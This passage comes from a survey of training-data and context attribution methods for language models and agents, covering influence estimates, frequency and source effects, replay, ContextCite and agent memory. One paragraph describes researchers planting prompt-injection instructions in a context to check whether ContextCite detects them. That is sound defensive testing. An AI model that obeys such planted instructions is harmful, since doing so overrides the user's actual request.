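|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
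| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Gradient products without a Hessian | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. Redundancy was only one of the causes. Yu and colleagues gave every model about the same number of training steps on the fact documents, so each model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50. TRAK's compression of the gradients also contributed to the drop. When the researchers kept about 127,000 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000, recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51.

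The look-alikes affected EK-FAC partly because they were short, at about 12 tokens each, while the real documents had about 240 or more. The standard score averages over a document's tokens, so a short document with one relevant token can score higher than a long one with several. Summing the token scores instead raised EK-FAC's recall with look-alikes from 0.06 to 0.44.

The number of facts generally mattered less than redundancy or look-alikes, but EK-FAC was an exception. With ten documents per fact, its recall on the function task fell from 0.67 with 50 facts to 0.22 with 100.

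BM25 did well because the correct documents contained words that no others did. Each function has its own name, which appears in both the question and the real documents. A look-alike shares the phrase "the output of" with the question, but so do thousands of others, so BM25 gives the phrase almost no weight. The sorting rules have the same weakness as a test, since each rule uses its own set of properties and the question repeats them. Real facts often lack such distinctive words. A search for "Marie Curie", "born" and "Warsaw" would also return pages about her husband, her museum and other people from the city. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that future tests should remove this shortcut.

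Representation similarity failed for nearly the opposite reason. The look-alikes resemble the question in form, and the model's last-layer activations reflected that resemblance so strongly that every look-alike for a function ranked above all the real documents about that function.

BM25 also took about five seconds to search 500 documents, while the job that calculated EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores took almost three hours on a graphics processor.

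### Why confident tokens vanish from the score

The gradient methods missed documents that BM25 found easily, so Yu and colleagues looked at the scores of individual tokens. One document about a sorting rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Its highest-scoring tokens were the names of the objects, while the possible answers, "Cedar" and "Birch", scored low.

The loss function explains much of this. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, −ln p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)), which compares the correct token with all the others together. Their derivatives with respect to p are

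cross-entropy: −1/p

negative log-odds: −1/p − 1/(1 − p) = −1/(p(1 − p))

The first equals the second multiplied by 1 − p. Both losses depend on the model's weights only through p, so the chain rule gives the same relation for the gradients:

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in length. The factor is 0.7 for a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.3, and 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99. After fine-tuning, the model predicts the value of a planted function with near certainty, so the token that states the fact contributes almost nothing to the document's score. A harmless word that is hard for the model to predict can contribute 70 times as much.

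This is the same problem that makes influence estimates miss a fact learned from two documents.

The correction is to calculate the gradients from the negative log-odds, which removes the factor of 1 − p. The second change is to score a document by the average of its ten highest token scores, so that the many irrelevant tokens no longer dilute the few that state the fact. For gradient products without a Hessian, on one model trained with 50 documents per fact and look-alikes, the two changes had these effects:

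| | All tokens | Ten highest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across six gradient methods and all the datasets, the combination raised recall by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points, but the results varied widely. EK-FAC reached a recall of 1.00 on the functions, with or without look-alikes, but only 0.55 on the sorting rules. TrackStar went from 0.03 to 0.13 when there were look-alikes.

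The original version of TRAK has no token scores, so the researchers could only remove the factor of 1 − p from its formula. With look-alikes, this raised average recall from 0.00 to 0.24. The model had memorised the real documents much more thoroughly than the look-alikes, so the factor had been giving the look-alikes roughly 20 to 30 times more weight than the real documents. Without look-alikes, removing the factor made almost no difference, and recall still fell to 0.07 with 50 documents per fact. Confident predictions therefore do not explain why TRAK's recall is low when many documents state the same fact.

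The corrected score also no longer estimates the effect of a small change to the actual training run, because it omits the factor of 1 − p. That factor belongs in an influence estimate because the model trained on cross-entropy, under which a well-learned token has little effect on the next training step. Only experiments can therefore justify the correction.

CATT's fine-tuning also reduced the models' general performance unusually sharply. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, Qwen3.5-4B answered 49.5% of questions correctly before fine-tuning. One version trained on the functions answered 31.5% correctly, and one trained with look-alikes answered 19.7%. Methods that work on these models may behave differently on a model that learned its facts during normal pre-training.

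### Removing the selected documents

Yu and colleagues therefore tested the correction on FTRACE-TREX, a public dataset of about 1.56 million training examples with real facts, annotated to show which examples state each fact. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on this data and chose 50 facts that the model learned from it. The annotations list 11,522 examples for these facts, so each method selected that many to remove. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model again without the selected examples, using eight random seeds for each gradient method. Models trained on all the data answered 86% of the 50 questions about these facts correctly.

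| Examples removed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Share of annotated examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 9 | 100% |
| Chosen by BM25 | 15 | 76% |
| Chosen by TRAK | 8 | 13% |
| Chosen by TRAK, corrected | 40 | 24% |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 30 | 17% |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, corrected | 44 | 27% |

Removing every example that was supposed to state the facts lowered the model's score by only 9 points, so the model could usually answer without them. Removing the examples picked by corrected EK-FAC left most of those in place but lowered the score by 44 points, or 46 when EK-FAC rated each example by its ten highest-scoring tokens. Park and colleagues had found a similar difference between BM25 and TRAK on this dataset.

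This result supports the correction because it measures what happens when the data change. It is also consistent with the gap that Chang and colleagues found between documents that state a fact and documents that change the answer. Some of the influential examples seem to have taught a general pattern, such as what sort of answer to give when asked for a person's birthplace. The corrected EK-FAC selection also lowered accuracy by about 15 points on thousands of other facts of the same types, while accuracy on other types of facts changed little.

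Token selection, which mattered so much in CATT, made only a small difference here, at most six points in either direction. Researchers can tune the number of tokens to keep when they know the right documents, but in practice they usually do not. All the figures come from the same 50 facts, so repeating the training reduces the noise from random seeds but does not show how the methods would rank on other facts.

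### When methods disagree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared the rankings that 12 methods produced. The methods came from four families, which used gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks, including maths, code and reading comprehension, and compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and task.

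Methods from different families agreed little. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on embedding models. In a second test, the researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used word overlap and the other used embeddings. The pattern was similar across models.

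Methods within a family also disagreed at times. Some gradient methods predicted each other's choices well, although their full rankings hardly correlated on average. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the whole ranking. Another possible explanation is that the test fits a separate weight for each query, which can be negative, so two methods that rank documents in exactly opposite orders also count as predictable. Positive correlations on some queries and negative ones on others would then cancel out in the average.

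The researchers also read the top results for 60 comparisons. BM25 often matched documents that shared a template, such as an instruction to answer as a certain persona. Gradients and internal states sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about when the model's training data ended. These documents have different subjects, but both contain a statement that the model can't provide something.

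Schoenegger and Roth did not measure which methods were accurate. Disagreement between methods cannot show which are, but it does limit how accurate they can all be. If two rankings have no correlation with each other, and their correlations with the true effects of removing documents are a and b, then a² + b² cannot exceed 1, so a and b cannot both be above 0.71. At least one of the methods must be a poor guide to those effects, though it may still be good at something else, as BM25 was at finding documents that state a fact.

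Agreement between methods is weak evidence of accuracy when they share a flaw. In CATT, most of the gradient methods used cross-entropy and missed the same documents, so agreement among them would have been misleading. Agreement between a word search and a gradient method is stronger evidence, because the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

The low agreement is another reason to be cautious about using a keyword search to choose candidates for gradient scoring, as Grosse and colleagues did in some of their experiments. Schoenegger and Roth recommend filtering with a method from the same family that takes less compute. They also warn that someone who wants to support or deny a claim about the influence of certain data could try several methods and report only the one that gives the answer they want.

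## How frequency, order and reliability in training affect what a model relies on

Attribution methods start from an output and look for the experiences behind it. Researchers can also start from the training data. They choose information that appeared often or rarely, or control the order and apparent source of documents, and then test how the model behaves. This can reveal general tendencies even when the effect of any single document is too small to measure.

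### Common and rare numbers, tasks and facts

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) examines whether language models do better arithmetic with numbers that are common in their training data. The researchers used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and two smaller models. All three were trained on the Pile, a public text dataset, so the researchers could count how often each number occurs in it. They showed the model a few solved examples, then asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" Their main measure is the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

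With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. It got 88% of the additions right, with a gap of 17 points. For converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the gap disappeared with eight examples. Even the rare numbers occur millions of times in the Pile.

Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, because they did not change the training data. Numbers such as 10 and 20 are common and also easy to multiply by, which could explain part of the gap. The paper cites experiments by Kassner and colleagues (2020) and Wei and colleagues (2021), who varied the pre-training data and found that frequency helps determine whether a model memorises facts and verb forms.

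McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, compared common and rare versions of tasks that are about equally complex. A shift cipher, for example, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, although the procedure is the same. They also varied how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text, which should not matter when a task has only one right answer. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

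| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common or probable version | Accuracy, rare or improbable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin, a word game | How common the rules are | 42% | 23% |
| Reversing a list of words | How probable the answer is | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | How probable the answer is | 51% | 13% |

In one case, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence whose letters had each been shifted 12 places in the alphabet. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

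In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did about equally well on common and rare tasks, but did better on the common ones when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letter of each word, but used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. A test that measures only accuracy can therefore miss a frequency effect that extra reasoning offsets.

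*Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that writes a general strategy for a task into the prompt. On shift ciphers, it helped most with uncommon shifts, so explicit instructions can partly make up for what a model did not learn well in training. Current models are much stronger than those in these studies and may show such effects only on harder tasks, as o1 did.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that across six checkpoints of OLMo, a model with public training data, a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether the model recalled it. The relationship appeared early in training and became stronger. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. It measured how well a linear formula captured each relation inside the model by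 testing whether researchers could use the formula to change the model's answers. This score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two items occurred together and 0.66 with how often the first item occurred. Learned associations therefore seem to depend more on how often two items occur together than on how often each occurs, although this evidence is also correlational.

### Documents that contradict each other

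Frequency cannot determine which of two answers a model favours when both appear equally often in training. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some datasets the errors were random, and in others they followed one false rule for each type of problem.

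The usual test compares the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This is misleading when the error can take many forms. Suppose that a model only reproduces the frequencies in its data, and that there are ten possible errors. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05, so the correct answer wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov's measure counts all the possible errors together:

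share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors)

For the model in this example, the share is exactly 0.5.

When the errors were random, the correct answer's share was 59.0% in the largest model of the main experiment, which had 86 million parameters. The usual test greatly exaggerated this preference, giving 87.4%. The three smaller models showed no preference for correct answers. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% in all four models, so training gave no protection against these errors. The share was closer to 50% when the correct and false answers had the same length. In a separate experiment, the false rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution, and the correct answer was preferred, with a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception. He also withdrew an earlier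 experiment as evidence that models favour answers that are easier to compress, because the effect vanished under the new measure.

Writing style can also affect which version of a fact a model relies on when its training texts disagree. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on biographies of 1,000 fictional people. For each person, five texts in one style gave one set of details, and five in another style gave different ones. The fine-tuned model assigned a higher probability to the newspaper-style version than to the novel-style version for 63.9% of the details, and than to the social media version for 60.7%. It assigned a higher probability to the version with good spelling than to the one with poor spelling for 59.5%. The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel.

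Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to invented newspapers and controlled how many other documents agreed with each newspaper. When two newspapers had equal support, the model showed almost no preference between them. When one had more support, the model favoured its version even for people whose details appeared in no other document. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that pre-training text usually carries no information about its source, so style may be a model's main clue to reliability.

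### Learning which source to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, removed any clue from style by using random strings as source labels. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B in two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one label always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other label never did.
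2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases with both labels, but without any questions about them.

When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable label. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. Nothing in the second stage favoured either label, so the first stage must have changed how much the model learned from each definition. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

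The researchers also ran a version in which the labels were right only 95% of the time. The model then relied more on the label than on whether a definition agreed with the answers in the training data. When the researchers directly asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new label than on those with the reliable label, a result that remains unexplained.

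Gradients partly explain this. After the first stage, a new definition's gradient was closer in direction to the gradients of the matching questions when the definition had the reliable label. TracIn uses the same kind of comparison to estimate influence, so two definitions that differ only in their label can have different influence on the same answer. Simple classifiers could not detect from the model's activations which label an alias had come with, so the model probably does not look up the label when it answers.

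This complicates attribution. If the model answers a question about a new alias correctly, it learned the answer from one definition, but documents about other people affected how much it learned from that definition. A text search would find the definition but not those other documents.

### Recent and older lessons

The order of training also leaves a trace in a model's activations. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about aliases, one set after another. They averaged the model's activations for each set, and the six averages fell in training order along a single direction. A linear probe could distinguish aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases it had not been trained on.

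Training on an old set again moved it to the "most recent" end, but training on a set for longer also moved it towards that end, so the direction does not measure recency alone. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe was still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations were much less informative about individual training examples. When two stages used the same aliases but different questions, probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even this signal.

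Krasheninnikov and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to state which of two training stages an alias had appeared in, and it was right for about 80% of aliases not used in that fine-tuning. This shows that a model can use information about training order, but they do not claim that models use it when answering ordinary questions.

Other experiments do show an effect of order on later learning. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) compared models pre-trained on text in chronological order with models pre-trained on the same text in shuffled order. The chronological models needed 44% to 52% fewer training steps to update facts that change over time. This held in four pairs of models with 110 million parameters each.

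Later training can also change which documents have a detectable effect on a model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared versions of the language model OLMo 2 trained with and without certain documents, before and after both versions received the same further training to follow instructions and solve problems. On average, nine tenths of the documents' raw effect survived. But for documents the model had seen only once, the effects before and after the further training had a correlation of 0.32. It is therefore hard to tell from the average effect which documents still matter in the finished model.

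### From a tendency to one answer

The biographies by Li and colleagues illustrate why a tendency cannot explain a particular answer. Out of 1,000 details, the model would favour the newspaper version over the novel version for about 639. If style had no effect, it would favour the newspaper version for about 500 by chance. Assuming newspaper style never counted against a detail, it changed the result for about 139 details, or about one in five of those 639, but the experiment does not show which ones.

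Outside such experiments, frequency, order and source also vary together. A fact may appear in many old forum posts and in one recent newspaper article that contradicts them. The experiments mostly vary one factor while holding the others fixed, so they do not say which would win in that case. The outcome could also depend on the prompt. When retrieved documents disagree, for example, repeating a claim can outweigh the credibility of its source, as Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?*

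### Replay by priority

Some reinforcement learning methods use an explicit rule to give certain experiences priority. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, such as moves in a video game, and receives rewards. Many agents store each step as a transition, which records the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. They then train repeatedly on these stored transitions, a process called replay. Ordinary replay picks transitions at random with equal probability. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul et al., 2015) introduced a method that picks surprising transitions more often.

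The measure of surprise is the temporal-difference error:

δ = reward + γ × estimated value of the next situation − estimated value of the current situation

The value of a situation is the total reward the agent expects from then on, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose there is no discount, so γ is 1. If the agent expected a total of 5, received 1 and now expects 8 more, the error is 1 + 8 − 5 = 4. A transition's priority p is the absolute size of its error plus a small constant. The probability of replaying transition i is

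P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

where α sets how strongly priority counts. For three transitions with priorities 4, 1 and 1, the probabilities are:

| Priority | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

With α = 0.5, for example, the square roots are 2, 1 and 1, so the first transition has a probability of 2/4.

An agent may frequently replay a transition that has little influence on its later decisions. Priority measures how wrong the agent's estimate was, and Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a poor guide to how much the agent can learn from the transition. For example, a reward that varies at random can remain surprising even if the agent learns nothing useful from it. New transitions also start with the highest priority, before the agent has calculated their error. Conversely, once an agent has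 learned to avoid a cliff by falling off it, the fall is no longer surprising, so the agent may rarely replay it, even though what it learned still affects every step it takes near the edge.

The method also makes updates from frequently replayed transitions smaller, to correct for the uneven sampling. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies replay to language models, gives the correction as

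wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β, divided by the largest such value

where N is the number of stored transitions and β rises to 1 during training. In the example with α = 1 and β = 1, the weights are 0.25, 1 and 1. The agent replays the first transition four times as often as each of the others, but every update from it counts only a quarter as much. The two effects cancel out, so a replay log alone would overstate that transition's influence.

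### Removing trajectories from an agent's past

To find out which experiences an action depended on, Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) retrained agents without some of their data. They worked with offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of observations, actions and rewards. The method has four steps, which *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study, also followed:

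1. Convert each trajectory into a list of numbers and group similar trajectories into clusters.
2. Train one agent on all the data, then train another for each cluster, leaving that cluster out.
3. Put all the agents in the same situation and compare their actions.
4. Credit the original action to a cluster whose removal changes it strongly, favouring clusters whose removal leaves the rest of the data similar to the original set.

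The reproducibility study used a simple grid world, Atari games and a simulated running robot. Unlike the experiments on frequency and style, this method explains one action in one situation. It is a leave-one-out test applied to clusters, so it can miss a cluster's effect when other clusters contain similar data. It also attributes the action to a single cluster, even if the action depended on a combination of several.

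*Know your Trajectory* (2025) notes that clusters of trajectories can be hard to interpret, and proposes scoring trajectories with the agent's own value estimates instead. Rishav, Nath and colleagues argue in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that even one trajectory can be too coarse an explanation, because it may contain several distinct behaviours. They divide trajectories into shorter segments and attribute actions to those.

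*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) develops data attribution for agents that learn online, gathering new data as they go. According to the paper, earlier explanation methods for online learning need an agent that already performs fairly well, which limits their use while the agent is still learning. Its framework is local, meaning it estimates influence at a particular stage of training, so it can miss how an early experience affects the data the agent gathers later.

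## Removing items from a prompt or a memory store

To find out whether a recorded trajectory shaped an agent's action, researchers had to train another agent without it. Experience in the prompt is much easier to test, because a researcher can delete a sentence and rerun the model with the same weights, usually in seconds.

The results are also less noisy than those of retraining, because a fixed model gives practically the same probabilities each time it processes the same prompt. The researcher can compute the probability of the original answer with and without the sentence, so they don't need to generate a new one.

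### ContextCite

Deleting one sentence at a time takes one run per sentence and reveals nothing about joint effects. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random groups of sentences instead:

1. Split the context into sources. These are usually sentences, but they can also be words, paragraphs or whole documents.
2. Keep each source with probability one half and delete the rest.
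3. Compute the probability p of the original answer with the shortened context, and convert it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random subsets.
5. Fit a linear formula to the results and read its weights as the scores.

The formula is

predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if source i is in the prompt and 0 if not. This is a datamodel with parts of the prompt in place of training examples. Log-odds suit a linear formula better than probabilities, because they have no upper or lower limit.

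As with datamodels, the fit uses LASSO, a form of regression with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. This lets the method work with fewer runs than there are sources. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough for an accurate fit. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

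Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The tasks were answering questions about a Wikipedia article, answering questions that require several documents, and summarising news. The team measured how far the log-probability of a statement fell after they deleted the highest-scoring sources, and also used the linear datamodeling score. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and semantic similarity.

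The researchers also planted instructions in the context that were meant to override the user's request, an attack known as prompt injection. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The test is a useful check because the researchers knew what had caused the unwanted answer.

If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, ContextCite should identify the misread sentence, even though that sentence does not support the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this to detect errors. They gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sources and asked whether its statement was correct. Its replies predicted accuracy better than when it received the whole context.

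Like most earlier attribution methods, ContextCite tracks the exact wording of the answer and not its meaning.

### Two notes that say the same thing

Suppose an assistant retrieves three notes before it orders lunch for a colleague. Note A reads "Priya is allergic to peanuts", note B reads "Priya can't eat peanuts" and note C reads "Priya likes noodles". The assistant orders peanut-free noodles. Suppose the log-odds of this order are −3 without any notes, having at least one peanut note adds 4, and note C adds 1.

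Fitting the linear formula to all eight subsets, without a penalty, gives

predicted log-odds = −2 + 2a + 2b + c

| Notes in the prompt | Actual log-odds | Predicted log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | 3 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| C and one of A or B | 2 | 1 |
| Only one of A or B | 1 | 0 |
| Only C | −2 | −1 |
| None | −3 | −2 |

Note A's weight of 2 is the average of its effect when B is absent, which is 4, and its effect when B is present, which is 0. B is present in the actual prompt, so deleting only A leaves the log-odds unchanged, although the formula predicts a drop of 2. Deleting both peanut notes lowers the log-odds by 4, as the formula predicts.

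As with redundant training documents, leave-one-out gives A and B an effect of 0. It gives C an effect of 1, so the note about noodles appears to be the only one that mattered.

The LASSO penalty can make the linear fit even more misleading. When the fit uses all eight subsets, the penalty lowers each weight by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 1, the weights become 1, 1 and 0, and the 0 belongs to the only note whose removal would change the log-odds. A good test score doesn't rule out such mistakes. Without the penalty, the formula's linear datamodeling score across the eight subsets is 0.81.

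*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests this kind of redundancy by adding partial or near-identical copies of retrieved passages to a prompt. It reports that methods based on each source's marginal effect fail when sources overlap in this way. Scoring sources in groups can help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions of correlated features, and gives a positive result for group scores. In the lunch example, treating A and B as one source makes the linear formula exact. Grouping requires knowing which sources belong together, which is easy for near-copies but harder when two different notes imply the same thing.

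### Fewer runs and longer answers

Later methods use fewer runs or less compute per run. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results so far to choose which subset to test next. It reports needing up to 30% fewer model queries than existing approaches, with attributions at least as good. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists other ways to estimate leave-one-out effects efficiently, including reusing cached computations, scoring sources in a hierarchy and running a proxy model. It also studies how many model calls are needed to approximate all the leave-one-out effects at once, assuming stability.

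*TokenShapley* (2025) scores individual tokens with Shapley values, which divide credit between duplicates. The exact calculation covers every subset of the tokens in the context. Even 30 tokens have more than a billion subsets, so long contexts need approximations.

In long answers, ContextCite can also miss indirect influence, because it keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed when explaining a statement. Suppose a model copies an order number from the user's message into its notes and later uses it to issue a refund. Deleting the user's message may barely affect the refund step, because the fixed notes still contain the number. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore traces influence through the model's intermediate text back to the prompt.

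*Tokengeist* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversations in which an agent uses tools over several turns. It first attributes an output to earlier text, then attributes that text to still earlier text. With ContextCite as the scoring method and Qwen2.5-7B as the model, this raised the share of correct original sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%.

### Agents that copy stored cases

Many agents built on language models save past tasks together with what they did, and retrieve the most similar cases as examples for a new task. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. The first writes code to answer questions about health records and retrieves four cases per task. The second predicts a path for a self-driving car and retrieves one case. The third identifies attacks in network traffic and retrieves three. Most of the experiments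 used GPT-4o-mini.

Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored cases and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The researchers compared four rules for adding new cases. The strictest rule simulated a human reviewer by comparing the agent's output with the correct answer.

| Cases added to memory | Health records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
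| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every case gave worse results than storing none, though the difference was tiny for network attacks. Xiong and colleagues also found that the more a task resembled the retrieved cases, the more the agent's output resembled the outputs in those cases. They call this experience-following, and found it with both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

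The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. The researchers also compared running averages, which can hide large differences between individual tasks. A separate experiment with the driving agent is more convincing. For each task, the researchers retrieved the same cases but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. Performance differed immediately, so errors in the stored outputs must have affected the agent's new outputs.

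When the agent stored all its outputs, or only those that a language model approved, this gap widened over time because the agent made new errors from flawed examples and then saved them as examples for later tasks. With the strict check, the gap closed. After about 2,000 tasks, the agent did better with its own outputs than with the correct ones, so the most accurate example isn't always the most useful.

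An agent can make mistakes even when it relies on a successful case. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that agents tend to follow successful past trajectories, and that following corrected trajectories too literally can cause errors when the context changes slightly.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting cases that had been retrieved several times and had led to poor results on average. With the strict check, this raised accuracy on health records from 38.9% to 42.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, the same deletion rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. The rule can also misattribute results, because it scores every retrieved case by the result of the task, even if the agent used only one of them.

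### What an agent retrieved and what it used

A retrieval log doesn't show whether an earlier run changed the agent's output, so *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) sets out a scheme for judging this from the agent's transcript. The agent may use the run to correct a stored lesson, fill in a detail the lesson left open, or learn a new fact. If it says only that the run agrees with its plan, it already had the information, so deleting the run might change nothing.

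The scheme counts a run as used if the agent says it took information from the run or acts on information that only the run contains. Acting on the information is stronger evidence, because an agent can mention a source that did not affect its decision. Deleting the run from the prompt and repeating the step tests the run's effect directly.

Deleting a case from the memory store measures how the whole system compensates for its absence. The search will usually retrieve the next most similar case instead, which may contain the same advice, and the deleted case may have influenced later cases that are still in the store. To measure a case's direct effect on a single step, researchers can delete it from that step's prompt.

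A memory store can contain a lot of redundancy. When Xiong and colleagues regularly deleted rarely retrieved cases from the health records agent's store, it ended with 379 cases instead of 1,881, but accuracy fell only from 31.4% to 30.3%.

The value of a retrieved memory also depends on which other memories are retrieved with it. *UpliftMem* (2026) points out that an agent's records show the result only for the set of memories it used, so comparing that set with alternatives requires further runs. On a task with many steps, each run may take a different course, and a researcher may need several to distinguish a memory's effect from chance.

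The measured effect of a memory also depends on the outcome chosen, because a memory can change what an agent does without changing whether it succeeds. *From Language to Action* (2026) gave robot agents up to three stored attempts at a task. The effect on success was inconclusive and varied between models and tasks, but the agents made fewer tool calls on average. The researchers suspect that false memories weakened the benefit, because the agents labelled their own attempts as successes or failures and were sometimes wrong.

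### When the prompt contradicts the weights

Researchers can also use prompts to compare the influence of a document with that of training. They first ask a question without any documents to find out what the model learned, then add a passage that gives a different answer and ask again. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls the disagreement between the passage and what the model learned a context-memory conflict. It distinguishes this from contradictions between passages and from contradictions within the model's own knowledge, which show up when rewording a question changes the answer.

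Models usually follow a passage in the prompt over the answer they learned in training if the passage is coherent and nothing else in the prompt raises that answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models under these conditions. Four followed the passage 97% to 100% of the time for low-certainty facts and 94% to 99% of the time for high-certainty facts. These rates may not apply when the prompt contains several sources or mentions the model's own answer.

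The way researchers write the false passage affects the result. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced a name in an existing passage, which can leave other details that no longer fit. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes the difference in results to how plausible the passages were. In a controlled study by Du and colleagues (2024), assertive wording also made models more likely to follow a passage. In a study of real documents by Hagström and colleagues (2025), it had almost no correlation with how much models used them.

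The type of fact also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments comparing stable facts with changing or disputed ones, because training data may contain conflicting versions of the latter. Some retrieval systems use a fact's popularity to guide their use of documents, but popularity was not the best predictor of whether a model's answer would follow a passage.

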